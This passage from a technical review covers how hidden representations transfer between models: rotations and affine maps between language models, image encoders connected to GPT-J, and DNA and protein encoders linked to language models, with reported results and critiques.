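| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 3.07 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.53 |

Every one-way stitch did worse than both of the models it joined. Chen and colleagues describe these losses as close to those of the original models, which is fair for GPT-2 small into medium, where the stitch almost matches the small model. The gap for Gemma is large. A loss of 2.36 corresponds to a typical probability of about 9% for the correct word piece, and a loss of 3.28 to about 4%.

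The last column helps explain the gap. Converting a vector from Gemma 2B to 9B and back loses almost nothing, so the converted vector still contains nearly everything the small model needs, but the large model's later layers can't make full use of it.

Chen and colleagues also used the maps to transfer smaller components between models, including *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called *features*, from a large dictionary. Many features have a recognisable meaning. An autoencoder trained on Gemma 2B left 21% of the variance in that model's hidden states unexplained, and 42% after its transfer to the 9B model. For Pythia, starting training from a transferred autoencoder reduced the computation needed to reach high levels of accuracy by 30% to 50%.

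In the GPT-2 pair, features that respond to sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while features that respond to meaning, such as food or animals, tended to transfer either well or badly.

*Steering vectors* gave similarly mixed results. Researchers shift a model's hidden states along these directions to change its behaviour, in this case to make it reply in another language. Chen and colleagues converted each vector and reset the strength of the shift to suit the receiving model. A converted German vector from Gemma 9B made the 2B model reply in German to 79% of prompts, compared with 81% for the 2B model's own vector. The French figures were 77% and 83%. But the converted Hungarian vector worked on only 6% of prompts, compared with 72% for the model's own, and the converted Latvian vector worked on none, compared with 50%.

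Transfer generally worked better for languages that were more common in the web text. The failures may therefore be due to the data used to fit the map, and the two models could still represent Latvian in compatible ways.

### When a rotation is enough

Theory gives some reason to expect that translating between language models requires an affine map, which is more flexible than a rotation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) cites results that the usual next-word training objective determines a representation only up to an invertible linear map. Some objectives that compare pairs of examples determine it up to a rotation. Several experiments from 2026 nevertheless found that a rotation achieves most of the alignment between language models.

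In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different random seeds. At most internal layers, a sparse autoencoder trained on one copy reconstructed the other copies' activations less accurately than always guessing the average vector would. After McCann fitted one rotation for each pair of models at each layer, the autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of the variance. The rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones, so knowing one copy's axes doesn't help predict another's.

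This is weaker evidence for shared features than it seems. McCann ran the same test on a tiny transformer trained on sequences of brackets, where the rotation brought the explained variance to 97% or more. But the autoencoder also explained 94% to 98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance, so good reconstruction may require little more than matching those two statistics. A stricter test is whether each feature responds to the same words in both models. In Pythia, the average correlation between a feature's responses in the two models was close to zero before the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. The rotation therefore recovers much, but far from all, of the correspondence between individual features.

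Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, tested models with less in common. They used nine small language models, each trained on a single language, with separate vocabularies and training texts. For each pair of languages, they took about 5,000 translated sentences, fitted maps on 80% of them and tested whether a converted sentence's nearest neighbour was its translation. At the final layer, the averages over all 36 pairs were:

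| Map | Correct translation found | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 2.26 |
| Rotation | 88.7% | 0.69 |
| Affine | 81.4% | 0.44 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 80.9% | 0.46 |

The flexible maps put vectors closer to their targets, but the rotation found more translations. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because retrieval depends on angles, which the flexible maps distort.

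Retrieval accuracy with a rotation peaked at layers 6 to 8 of 12. Even when the candidates included the sentences used for fitting, it reached 98.1% for English to French, 98.7% for Russian, 97.7% for Chinese and 92.2% for Arabic. The fit was still poor in absolute terms. At layer 8, the error left after rotation was 79% to 93% as large as the target vectors in the four pairs examined. Most of this error lay outside the directions in which the target vectors vary most, so it had little effect on which sentence was retrieved.

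Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the receiver could use the rotated vectors. They ran the English model on "The capital of France is" and saved its hidden states at "France". They then ran the German model on the same sentence with a different country. From a chosen layer onwards, they replaced its hidden states at that country's name with the rotated ones from the English model. A trial succeeded if this raised the German model's probability for Paris.

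It did so in 85% of trials. The German model's own states for "France" succeeded in 98%, and random vectors in about half. Across five receiving languages, the rotation succeeded in 66% to 85% of trials and the receiver's own states in 76% to 98%. The researchers had fitted the rotation on averages over whole sentences, yet it also worked for single words and a task not used in the fitting. A trial counts as a success if the probability of "Paris" rises, so the model might still answer with another city.

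Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plato’s Key*, set a harder test, in which the receiver had to produce the new answer. They used 12 language models from eight families, with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. Given "The capital of Germany is", the receiver normally answers "Berlin". They replaced its hidden state at "Germany", at a single layer, with the source's converted state at "France", and counted a success if the answer became "Paris". The conversion was a rotation with one overall scale:

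ẑ = μ_B + s · R(z − μ_A)

Here z is the source's hidden state, μ_A and μ_B are the average hidden states of the source and receiver, R is the Procrustes rotation, and s scales the converted vectors to have the same overall spread as the receiver's hidden states. The map was fitted on fewer than 5,000 facts that both models could recall and tested on facts about other subjects.

Across 20 pairs of models, the median success rate was 41% (range 34% to 46%). Random and shuffled rotations never exceeded 2.2%. Using the receiver's own "France" state succeeded only 55% of the time, so the rotation achieved roughly three-quarters of what this kind of replacement allows. Rotating from model A to B and then from B to C kept a median of 99% of the accuracy of the direct map from A to C.

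Cheng and colleagues interpret the inserted state as a key that the receiver's later layers use to look up the answer in their own weights. In support of this, converted states recovered 18% of the facts that a receiver stored but failed to recall. But it is hard to rule out that the source's state for "France" already contains some information about Paris, in which case part of the answer would come from the source.

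### Close fits that the receiver can't use

Cheng and colleagues also tried more flexible maps. An ordinary ridge map did significantly better than the rotation in one of the 20 pairs and significantly worse in 11. Much of the problem was the length of the converted vectors. To see why, keep the rotation fixed and choose the scale s by least squares instead. The best value is

s = c · (spread of receiver's vectors / spread of source's vectors)

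where c is the overall cosine between the rotated vectors and their targets. If c is 0.6, least squares shrinks the converted vectors to 60% of the receiver's normal spread, because a short vector in a partly wrong direction is a smaller error than a long one. This improves the fit, but it gives the receiver unusually weak input. In the experiments, the least-squares scale did worse than the spread-matching scale in 13 pairs and better in none. When the researchers rescaled the ridge map's output, it beat the rotation in four pairs and lost in three.

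Ridge maps did worse in another application too. *StateBridge* (2026) describes a system in which language-model agents pass each other hidden states instead of text. In tests with Qwen3-4B, replacing the system's rotation with a ridge map lowered average accuracy from 82.4% to 74.9%, even though the ridge map had low reconstruction error. Accuracy fell by only about one point on school mathematics problems but by nearly 19 points on one of the programming tests.

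Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, found a more complete failure. They fitted a linear map from Pythia-160M to the receiver, Pythia-410M, after scaling the receiver's vectors to length 1. The converted vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the receiver's own, and the map explained 88% of the variance. They then inserted the converted vectors into the receiver while it answered 396 questions that each required combining several facts.

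| What the receiver got | Answers containing the correct phrase |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 8.8% |
| A text message from the source | 8.3% |
| A small amount of the converted vectors, added | 9.3% |
| Converted vectors in place of its own | 0.3% |
| The same, rescaled to normal length | 0.8% |
| Converted vectors from the wrong questions | 0.6% |
| Its own vectors, reinserted | 8.8% |

The half-point gain from adding converted vectors is well within what chance could produce. Replacing the receiver's own vectors with converted ones destroyed its performance, and the last row rules out a fault in the insertion procedure. Length was again part of the problem, since the converted vectors averaged 0.85 in length and the receiver's own about 69, but correcting this hardly helped.

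Two vectors with a cosine of 0.97 can still differ in important ways. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98 because they share a large first entry. If that entry is the same for every input, all the information is in the second entry, which has the opposite sign in the two vectors. Zhang and Xin's explained variance of 88% suggests that a shared component doesn't fully account for their high cosine, but the receiver may depend heavily on the 12% of variance left unexplained.

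The experiment is a poor test of whether hidden states can carry useful information between models, because the receiver already had the full question and its context, it answered fewer than one question in ten, and even a text message from the source didn't help. The failed replacement is more informative, but the failure may be specific to this map. Chen and colleagues, who fitted their map to vectors of natural length, also replaced every hidden state at one layer, between two other Pythia models, and got a weaker but working model.

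*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) also finds a mismatch between fit and use. Across 30 pairs of Qwen and Gemma models, better alignment does not mean better transfer of probes. One reason the two can differ is that multiplying all the converted vectors by the same positive number changes the fitting error but not how a linear probe ranks them.

In *NinaXander*, Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) connected a version of Pythia, a transformer, to RWKV, a recurrent model that carries forward a fixed-size summary instead of looking back at every earlier word. Both models had about 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, and they used the same word pieces, which made them easier to connect. They trained a nonlinear adapter to convert hidden states in both directions through a shared space, without using any task loss.

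The two models' vectors in the shared space had a correlation of 0.90, and the adapter explained 56% to 59% of the variance in the other model's hidden states. A plain affine map was nearly as good, explaining 49% to 54% on a sample of layers. The joined models could answer science questions and write grammatical text, but in all 16 comparisons they were less accurate than Pythia alone, which scored 65.3% on the ARC-Easy question set and 81.0% on SciQ. Only one significantly beat RWKV, the weaker parent, and that advantage disappeared under a different scoring method.

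Explained variance also failed to predict which joined models would do well. These are the results with RWKV's layers first and Pythia's after them:

| RWKV layers before the switch | Variance explained | ARC-Easy | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.0% | 59.6% | 70.9% |
| 9 | 55.5% | 59.0% | 67.7% |
| 17 | 57.5% | 48.6% | 54.5% |
| 25 | 56.7% | 47.0% | 51.1% |

The fit is almost the same at every cut, but accuracy on SciQ falls by nearly 20 points. Replacing the adapter with an affine map lowered this arrangement's accuracy by 8 to 23 points, although the affine map explained only about 7 percentage points less variance. The same replacement made little difference when Pythia's layers came first. A given loss of fit can therefore affect one receiving model much more than another.

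The adapter, trained on a collection of instructions and responses, worked much less well on other text. With five Pythia layers followed by 27 from RWKV, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was 3.9 on that collection, close to RWKV's own 3.4. On Wikipedia articles it was 45, against 11 for RWKV alone. An affine map fitted on Wikipedia text reduced the Wikipedia perplexity to 22, so part of the failure came from the adapter's narrow training data. Kotama and colleagues therefore claim only that the two models share a representation under favourable conditions, not that they share a general space of meaning.

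Geometric fit and successful transfer therefore need to be measured separately. Tests of transfer also need baselines, because replacing the receiver's vectors can itself reduce performance. In Cheng and colleagues' test, the 41% success rate would look mediocre without the comparison to 55% for the receiver's own vectors and 2.2% for the best control.

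## Image encoders connected to a language model by one linear layer

A text-only language model can't process a photograph, so it produces no hidden states for a converted image vector to match. Researchers instead train the linear map to minimise the loss on a task, usually captioning. Image encoders are still a fairly favourable case, because photographs show many of the things that people write about.

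In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) tested whether a single linear layer is enough to connect a frozen image encoder to a frozen language model. They reasoned that if the two models organise concepts in similar ways, the language model should be able to describe pictures from the layer's output.

### How the method works

The receiver was GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-J normally looks up a vector of 4,096 numbers for each word piece and passes the sequence of vectors to its first layer. The method adds image vectors to that sequence:

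1. Run the image through the frozen encoder to get k vectors, v₁ to vₖ. An encoder called BEIT, for example, produces 196 vectors of 1,024 numbers, one for each patch of the image.
2. Multiply each vector by the same matrix W, which gives pᵢ = W vᵢ, a vector of 4,096 numbers.
3. Place p₁ to pₖ before the text in GPT-J's input.
4. Let GPT-J predict the caption's words w₁, w₂ and so on, and adjust W to reduce the loss

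−Σₜ log P(wₜ | p₁, …, pₖ, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

The inserted vectors are a *soft prompt*, which means they can take any value and need not correspond to a word. In an ordinary prompt, every vector comes from GPT-J's lookup table.

For BEIT, W has about 4.2 million weights. Merullo and colleagues trained it for roughly ten passes over Conceptual Captions, a collection of about three million captioned web images. This is far more data than the thousand or so pairs that were enough to translate between two image encoders, but fewer pairs might have worked here too.

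### Three encoders and their controls

The encoders differed in how much language had shaped their training. BEIT learned to fill in hidden parts of images, without labels or text. NFRN50 learned to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. It processed no sentences, but the classes correspond to words, so language determined which distinctions it learned. CLIP learned to match images with their captions.

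Merullo and colleagues also fitted the layer to copies of BEIT and NFRN50 with random weights. This shows how well the layer and GPT-J can do without useful visual features. The copies' output still depends on the image, so this test differs from giving GPT-J no image, which the researchers tested separately on question answering.

The table shows the main results. CIDEr-D is higher when a caption uses the same informative words as human captions of the same image. CLIPScore uses a version of CLIP to rate how well a caption fits the image, so captions with related words can also score well, but it may be biased towards captions based on CLIP's own embeddings. Both caption scores are for COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. The last two columns give accuracy on questions about photographs, with zero or four solved examples in the prompt.

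| Encoder | CIDEr-D | CLIPScore | Questions, no examples | Questions, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No image | – | – | 20.6% | 37.0% |
| BEIT, untrained | 5.2 | 48.8 | – | – |
| NFRN50, untrained | 4.8 | 49.5 | 25.3% | 37.4% |
| BEIT | 22.3 | 63.6 | 24.9% | 31.7% |
| NFRN50 | 36.2 | 68.9 | 27.6% | 39.2% |
| CLIP | 54.9 | 76.2 | 33.3% | 40.3% |

Captions improve with the image encoder's exposure to language, but even BEIT, which was trained without language, does much better than the untrained encoders. Its gain over its untrained copy is about a third of CLIP's in CIDEr-D and just over half of CLIP's in CLIPScore, so its captions are often related to the image without using the right words. A version of BEIT with further training in image classification reached a higher CIDEr-D score of 51.0, which suggests that BEIT's design wasn't the main obstacle.

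Training more than the linear layer brought little benefit. MAGMA, an earlier system that also trains the CLIP encoder and extra layers inside GPT-J, scored 47.5 on CIDEr-D in the study's replication, lower than the version that kept both CLIP and GPT-J frozen.

The results on questions look much weaker. With four examples, CLIP adds only 3 points to what GPT-J achieves without an image, and BEIT lowers the score. The averages hide large differences between kinds of question, however:

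| Question begins | No image | BEIT | NFRN50 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What animal is" | 10.2% | 16.8% | 28.6% | 63.6% |
| "What sport is" | 22.0% | 36.6% | 36.7% | 67.6% |
| "What room is" | 15.0% | 24.0% | 39.3% | 65.9% |
| "Is the" | 64.1% | 58.9% | 64.6% | 61.1% |
| "How many" | 33.6% | 18.8% | 34.8% | 23.3% |

All three encoders help GPT-J with questions about the animal, sport or room in a picture. CLIP's losses come mostly from counting and yes-or-no questions, where guessing without an image already works fairly well. BEIT lowers accuracy on those and on many open questions, including those that begin "What kind of", where accuracy falls from 15.0% to 11.1%. On counting and yes-or-no questions, NFRN50, which supplies only two vectors per image, does about as well as GPT-J without an image, while BEIT, with 196, and CLIP, with 144, do worse. Long soft prompts may therefore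 interfere with GPT-J's use of the text, and BEIT's low average would then be weaker evidence that it supplies poor visual information. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for prompt length.

### Visual properties without exact categories

To find out what BEIT conveys, Merullo and colleagues captioned about 37,000 pictures of 50 kinds of animal. The caption named the right animal 59% of the time with CLIP, 43% with NFRN50, 13% with BEIT and 0.4% with the untrained NFRN50. BEIT's captions were usually right for a few animals, including zebras (77%) and tigers (75%), but almost never for raccoons or giant pandas.

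When the captions named the wrong animal, it was usually a similar one. The researchers measured this in two ways. The first, which is less convincing, is a similarity score based on distance in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. BEIT's mistakes averaged 0.80, about the same as those of the other two trained encoders, but choosing an animal at random gives 0.76.

The second measure is how closely the animals named in the captions match the real animal on a list of 85 properties, such as stripes, claws and living in the jungle. BEIT scored 0.89, against 0.71 for random animals and 0.74 for the untrained encoder. NFRN50 and CLIP scored 0.96 and 0.98, partly because they named the right animal more often. This is better evidence for the paper's conclusion that BEIT conveys visual properties but often misses the exact category.

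The problem seems to come mostly from BEIT rather than from the linear layer. Linear probes trained directly on the encoders' vectors usually recovered fine categories less well from BEIT than from the other two. However, BEIT beat NFRN50 on CIFAR-100, a set of very small images.

A similarity score would have missed most of this. Merullo and colleagues correlated each encoder's pairwise similarities between animal pictures with GPT-J's similarities between the captions, and the correlations were very low for every encoder. The score was also unusually high between BEIT and the untrained NFRN50, despite the large gap in their captions. However, the score used GPT-J's final hidden states, while the linear layer feeds into GPT-J's input, so the two tests compare different parts of the model.

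### What the language model supplies

Merullo and colleagues conclude that language and vision models represent concepts in structurally similar ways. But they trained the linear layer by backpropagating through GPT-J, so a good caption depends on both what the encoder distinguishes and what GPT-J can add.

They raise one form of this problem, which they call "LM runoff". If the soft prompt conveys only that the picture shows a beach, GPT-J may mention someone building a sandcastle, because the two often occur together in text. If the picture does show a sandcastle, the caption gets credit for a detail that the encoder may not have conveyed. They consider the effect very limited, and it can't explain why trained encoders do so much better than untrained ones, but it could still inflate the scores of encoders that convey only the general scene.

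Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, looked for where the model translates image information into words. Using the version with BEIT, they found the five entries in GPT-J's vocabulary closest to each projected vector. These words matched the image no better than words found the same way for random vectors (CLIPScores of 19.17 and 19.22, respectively). Nouns from human captions scored 27.89.

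They then found individual neurons inside GPT-J that respond to particular image content and make related words more likely. One, for example, responds to horses and promotes words such as "racing" and "ponies". Most of the influential neurons were between layers 5 and 10 of GPT-J's 28. Switching off up to 6,400 of them reduced the probability of the caption's main noun by 80% on average, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons in the same layers had little effect.

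Schwettmann and colleagues conclude that the translation happens inside GPT-J. Their intervention shows that GPT-J is needed to turn image vectors into words. Their comparison of the vectors with GPT-J's vocabulary is weaker evidence that the vectors have no meaning before GPT-J processes them, because a vector could represent a concept without resembling any single word's embedding.

### What the projected vectors resemble

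In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) compared image vectors with the hidden states of words in context. For example, the hidden state of "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks" contains information about the tower as well as the word. They ran about three million captions through each language model, stored hidden states from several layers, and looked up the states nearest to each image vector.

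Across 15 vision–language models, 68% of the image vectors had at least one related word among their five nearest neighbours, as judged by GPT-5. When the vectors were compared with the input vocabulary instead, the figure was 32%. The criterion is lenient, because a word also counts if it describes something elsewhere in the image or is only conceptually related. Most of the researchers' own models used a small nonlinear network as the connector, but switching to a linear one made no substantial difference. The results were also similar for DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text, although the captions produced with it were worse than those produced with encoders trained with text.

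Image vectors at the language model's input were often closest to text states from its middle layers, such as layer 8 or 16. This may explain why they look meaningless when compared with the input vocabulary. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) argues that reading image vectors through the model's output vocabulary can't show whether the meaning was already in the projected vectors or came from the language model.

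In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) connected a frozen CLIP encoder to a frozen Gemma-2-2B through a linear layer. They examined the image vectors inside the language model using sparse autoencoders that others had trained on its text states. In early layers, the autoencoders reconstructed the image vectors poorly and the active features seldom matched the picture. Both measures improved sharply around layer 18 of 26.

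This is compatible with the results of Krojer and colleagues, who found that image vectors change very little from layer to layer. Vectors that resemble text states from deeper layers would therefore be abnormal inputs for an early layer's autoencoder but more normal ones for a later layer's.

Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, found this pattern in Gemma models but not in Llama-3.1-8B. They then trained the linear layer with an added penalty for image vectors that the text autoencoders reconstruct poorly. The vectors now matched text features from the early layers, and the strongest features described the image about three times as often. Performance on standard tests mostly improved for Llama and fell slightly for the smallest Gemma model.

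Quite different linear layers can work about equally well with the same two models. Training on captions alone doesn't force image vectors to resemble text embeddings, and a good caption is weak evidence that they do.

### Categories left out of the fitting

GPT-J could name the 50 animals even if it and the encoder organised them differently. As with the random clouds stitched into ResNet-50, a linear map has enough freedom to send 50 clusters to whatever vectors GPT-J needs. Even sensible mistakes may only show that the encoder confuses animals that look alike. A stricter test uses categories that weren't used to fit the map.

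Ruthardt, Burghouts and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in the opposite direction, from text to images, in *Better Language Models Exhibit Higher Visual Alignment*. They froze DINOv2 and a language model and trained a linear layer to map the embedding of each class's name or description close to the embeddings of its pictures. They then tested the layer on classes left out of its training, assigning each picture to the class whose converted text embedding was closest. The two frozen models had probably already processed material about these classes.

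When arbitrary codes replaced the text embeddings, accuracy was 4.5%, close to chance, because an arbitrary code for one class carries no information about another. With class names, average accuracy over four datasets was 14.2% for BERT-Large (an older text encoder), 39.8% for Llama-3 8B and 42.8% for Gemma-2 9B. The relations the layer learned from some classes therefore carried over to others, which is better evidence of shared structure than captioning alone.

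Accuracy on the new classes also rose with the language model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, with a correlation of 0.77. This supports the idea that better language models align better with vision encoders, but the models also differ in size, training data and design. In a comparison that held size and training data fixed, models that predict the next word beat models that fill in missing words by 2.7 points on average. The study dates from the time of Llama-3 and Gemma-2, so it can't show whether the trend continues in today's much stronger models.

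Ruthardt and colleagues then built a general image classifier, ShareLock, with the same two kinds of frozen model but a four-layer network instead of the linear layer. Trained on 563,000 image–caption pairs, it reached 51.5% on ImageNet, while the original CLIP, trained on 400 million pairs, reached 68.4%. In a version trained on 2.8 million pairs, mapping text into the image space gave 54.5%, but mapping images into the text space gave only 22.4%. They suggest that text embeddings contain information, such as syntax, that can't be predicted from an image. Merullo and colleagues also mapped images towards text, but their layer only had to produce useful input for GPT-J, not reproduce a text embedding.

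ShareLock did badly on Winoground, where each pair of captions contains the same words in a different order. The best version picked the right images 12.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 88.5% for people. The alignment seems to capture which things are in a picture much better than how they relate to each other.

### Rotating word directions into vision models

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (November 2026), Murphy and Brostow tested whether a rotation could transfer an intervention between language and vision models. For each word, they found the direction in which a small push at a given layer most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They used these directions and did not convert hidden states.

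The calculation starts with uₜ, the vector that the model uses at its output to score word t. It also needs J, a matrix that describes how small changes at the chosen layer affect the final hidden state, averaged over many texts. The direction for word t is

vₜ = Jᵀuₜ

The same formula works for an image classifier, with a class in place of the word. Murphy and Brostow used some words to fit a Procrustes rotation between two models' directions and tested the rotation on other words.

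One test subtracted a language model's direction for "dog" from its direction for "elephant" and rotated the result. It then added this to the image vectors of Qwen3-VL-2B, a vision–language model, for one half of a picture showing two dogs side by side. Across 24 pairs of objects, Qwen3-VL named the new object only in the changed half in 92% of tests. The rate was 100% with Qwen3-VL's own directions and 0% with a rotation fitted on shuffled words.

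Part of this effect doesn't depend on the original object. On plain grey images, the same intervention produced the new object's name in 26% of cases. But the intervention does more than insert a name, because answers to questions about the object's attributes fit the new object in 74% of cases with it and 6% without it.

Qwen3-VL was trained on images paired with text, which could have created the alignment, so Murphy and Brostow then tested 19 ImageNet classifiers that had never processed text. Across 437 pairs of a classifier and a language model, adding a word's rotated direction from the language model to the classifier's image vectors multiplied the odds of the word's class by about 20 on average. Transfer from classifier to language model had an effect of about the same size.

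These effects are real but modest. On the paper's logarithmic scale, the rotated directions achieved 23% of the effect of the classifier's own directions, and 20% in the opposite direction. An unconstrained linear map did slightly better, with 27% and 23%. A rotation therefore captures most of the effect that a linear map can transfer, but both have much less effect than the receiver's own directions.

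About two-thirds of the increase in the classifiers also went to closely related classes. The intended class gained more than any closely related class in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance. As with BEIT, the general category transferred better than the exact one.

The classifiers had also learned distinctions that come from language, since each of their classes has a name. DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3, which train without labels, gave a different result. With a linear classifier attached, their directions had a neighbour overlap of 0.140 with those of language models, less than the 0.174 for networks with randomised layers. Ruthardt and colleagues could still use DINOv2's ordinary embeddings to match pictures with the names of new classes. So the directions that control a model's output can differ between models even when their embeddings are easy to map.

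## DNA and protein models connected to language models

Text about genes usually names them and rarely gives their sequences. A language model can therefore learn that faults in the gene CFTR cause cystic fibrosis and still be unable to recognise CFTR from its DNA. A DNA model learns from sequences without seeing the genes' names or descriptions. Connecting these two kinds of model is a harder test than connecting an image encoder to a language model.

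DNA is a string of chemical letters, each of which is A, C, G or T. The part of a gene that specifies a protein is its *coding sequence*. Cells read it three letters at a time, and each triplet stands for one amino acid in the protein's chain. Genes that descend from a common ancestor, called *homologs*, tend to have similar sequences and functions. A system can therefore answer a question about an unfamiliar gene by matching it to a known homolog, so a good test has to control for this.

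### Trained connectors

*ChatNT* (Richard, de Almeida and colleagues, 2024) uses a small transformer to connect the Nucleotide Transformer, a 500-million-parameter DNA encoder, to the frozen language model Vicuna-7B. The user writes a question in English with a placeholder for the DNA, and the connector's output vectors replace the placeholder. The connector is much more flexible than a linear layer. According to the model card on Hugging Face, it compresses 2,048 DNA vectors into 64. Richard and colleagues also trained the DNA encoder, which most systems of this kind keep frozen.

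The first version of the connector produced the same vectors whatever the question was. Giving it access to the question raised the average Matthews correlation coefficient (0 for guessing, 1 for perfect answers) from 0.71 to 0.77 on 18 DNA classification tasks. The Nucleotide Transformer alone, fine-tuned separately for each task, reached 0.69.

Richard and colleagues explain that because Vicuna is frozen, the connector must extract the information that answers the question as well as translate the DNA encoder's embeddings. For a yes-or-no question, the connector could in principle compute the answer and pass on a vector that makes Vicuna write "yes". ChatNT's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the DNA encoder and the language model represent anything in similar ways.

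BioReason has a simpler connector but trains more of the language model. It passes the output of Evo 2, a frozen DNA model, through one linear layer into the language model Qwen3. It trains Qwen3 first on worked answers and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses. For each question about a mutation, the system receives the normal and mutated DNA, along with text that names the gene and describes its biological pathway, and must name the resulting disease.

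Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Prot2Chat*, built a similar system for proteins. Their frozen encoder, ProteinMPNN, represents a protein's sequence and three-dimensional structure. An adapter with 89.7 million trained parameters converts the encoder's output into input vectors for LLaMA3. They also tuned LLaMA3 through 3.4 million added parameters. The table shows ROUGE-L scores on a set of protein questions. ROUGE-L measures word overlap with a reference answer, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

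| System | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| LLaMA3, unchanged | 15.4 |
| LLaMA3, tuned on protein sequences written as text | 17.0 |
| KIMI, a general language model, given a few examples | 24.2 |
| Prot2Chat without tuning of LLaMA3 | 26.8 |
| Prot2Chat | 47.9 |

Tuning LLaMA3 accounts for 21 of the 33 points that Prot2Chat gains over unchanged LLaMA3, although it involves less than 4% of the trained parameters. Some of that gain probably comes from learning how the reference answers are worded, since KIMI's score rose from 14.7 to 24.2 when it was only shown examples. On a different set of protein questions, without further training, Prot2Chat scored 9.6 and unchanged LLaMA3 scored 9.1. Wang and colleagues describe Prot2Chat's generalisation as strong, but these two scores give little support for that.

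### Which protein models align with text

Shu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models and Geometric Deep Models for Protein Representation*, looked at the choice of models. They paired four models of protein structure with three language models. For each pair, they trained small *projection heads* to bring a protein's structure embedding and the embedding of its description close together in a shared space. If gᵢ and tᵢ are the projected structure and text vectors of protein i, the alignment score is

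average of cos(gᵢ, tᵢ) − average of |cos(gᵢ, tⱼ)| for j ≠ i

A score near 1 means that matching vectors point the same way and mismatched ones are at right angles.

| Structure model | Gemma2-2B | Llama 3.1-8B | Llama 3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScanNet | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| GearNet | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| GVP | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| GAT | −0.05 | −0.07 | −0.06 |

Every alignment score was close to zero with untrained projection heads. After training, ScanNet and GearNet, which combine a graph of the protein's parts with detailed geometry such as angles, scored highest. GAT's scores stayed near zero with every language model, so training a projection head doesn't guarantee alignment.

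Larger language models aligned better with the three structure models that aligned at all. Shu and colleagues attribute this to richer information about proteins in the larger models. But larger models also have longer vectors, which give the projection head more parameters, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Alignment also improved with larger GearNet embeddings, two-layer projection heads, and fine-tuning the language model on text about proteins. Rarely studied proteins aligned worse than well-known ones.

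Shu and colleagues point out another problem with the score. Protein databases contain many homologs and several entries for what is essentially the same protein. The training treats these as mismatched pairs and pushes them apart, although their descriptions should be similar. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect how the data define a mismatch.

### Retrieval as a competitor

The same near-duplicates allow a much simpler method, which is to find the most similar protein with a known description and copy that description. *Rethinking Text-based Protein Understanding* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that simple retrieval can outperform language models built for proteins. Among later systems that develop this approach, *QProtFuse* (2026) uses one trained model to retrieve both similar proteins and suitable annotations. *ProtQueSt* adapts its search to the question and scores 37%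 higher than an earlier retrieval system on how well its answers match the biological terms in the reference.

A protein-to-text system can therefore describe a new protein accurately without having learned a general translation from protein structure to language. It may only have learned which known proteins resemble the new one. The natural baseline is to copy the description of the nearest known protein, and a connector's score means little without that comparison.

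### Systems that ignore the sequence

A connected system might also answer without using its biological encoder. *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?* (Fang, Fesser and colleagues, 2026) tested this in ChatNT, BioReason and BioReason-Pro by shuffling the sequence and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. Arc Institute's *BioReason-Pro* announcement describes that system as a combination of the protein model ESM3 with Qwen3. BioReason-Pro's score in the table is Fmax, which measures how well it predicts a protein's functions, and 1 is perfect.

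| System and task | Real sequence | Shuffled sequence |
|---|---|---|
| ChatNT, splice donor sites | 98.8% | 50.2% |
| ChatNT, a type of promoter | 97.1% | 57.7% |
| BioReason, disease | 84.7% | 84.7% |
| BioReason-Pro, protein function | 0.855 | 0.856 |

Splice donor sites are where cells start to cut a non-coding stretch out of a gene's copy, and promoters are where the copying of a gene begins. Shuffling probably destroys most of these sites, and half the test sequences already had none, so a system that uses the DNA should drop to about 50% accuracy, as ChatNT did. BioReason's accuracy stayed the same, although 7% of its answers changed.

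ChatNT's questions contain no text that reveals the answer, but BioReason's questions name the gene, and BioReason-Pro receives predicted functions as text. To test which input determines the answer, Fang and colleagues paired the sequence of one gene or protein with the text for another. BioReason's answer matched the text in 97.9% of conflicts and BioReason-Pro's in 99.7%. The answer from Prot2Text-V2, another protein system, matched the sequence rather than a conflicting protein name in 97.0% of cases, so connected systems don't always rely on the text.

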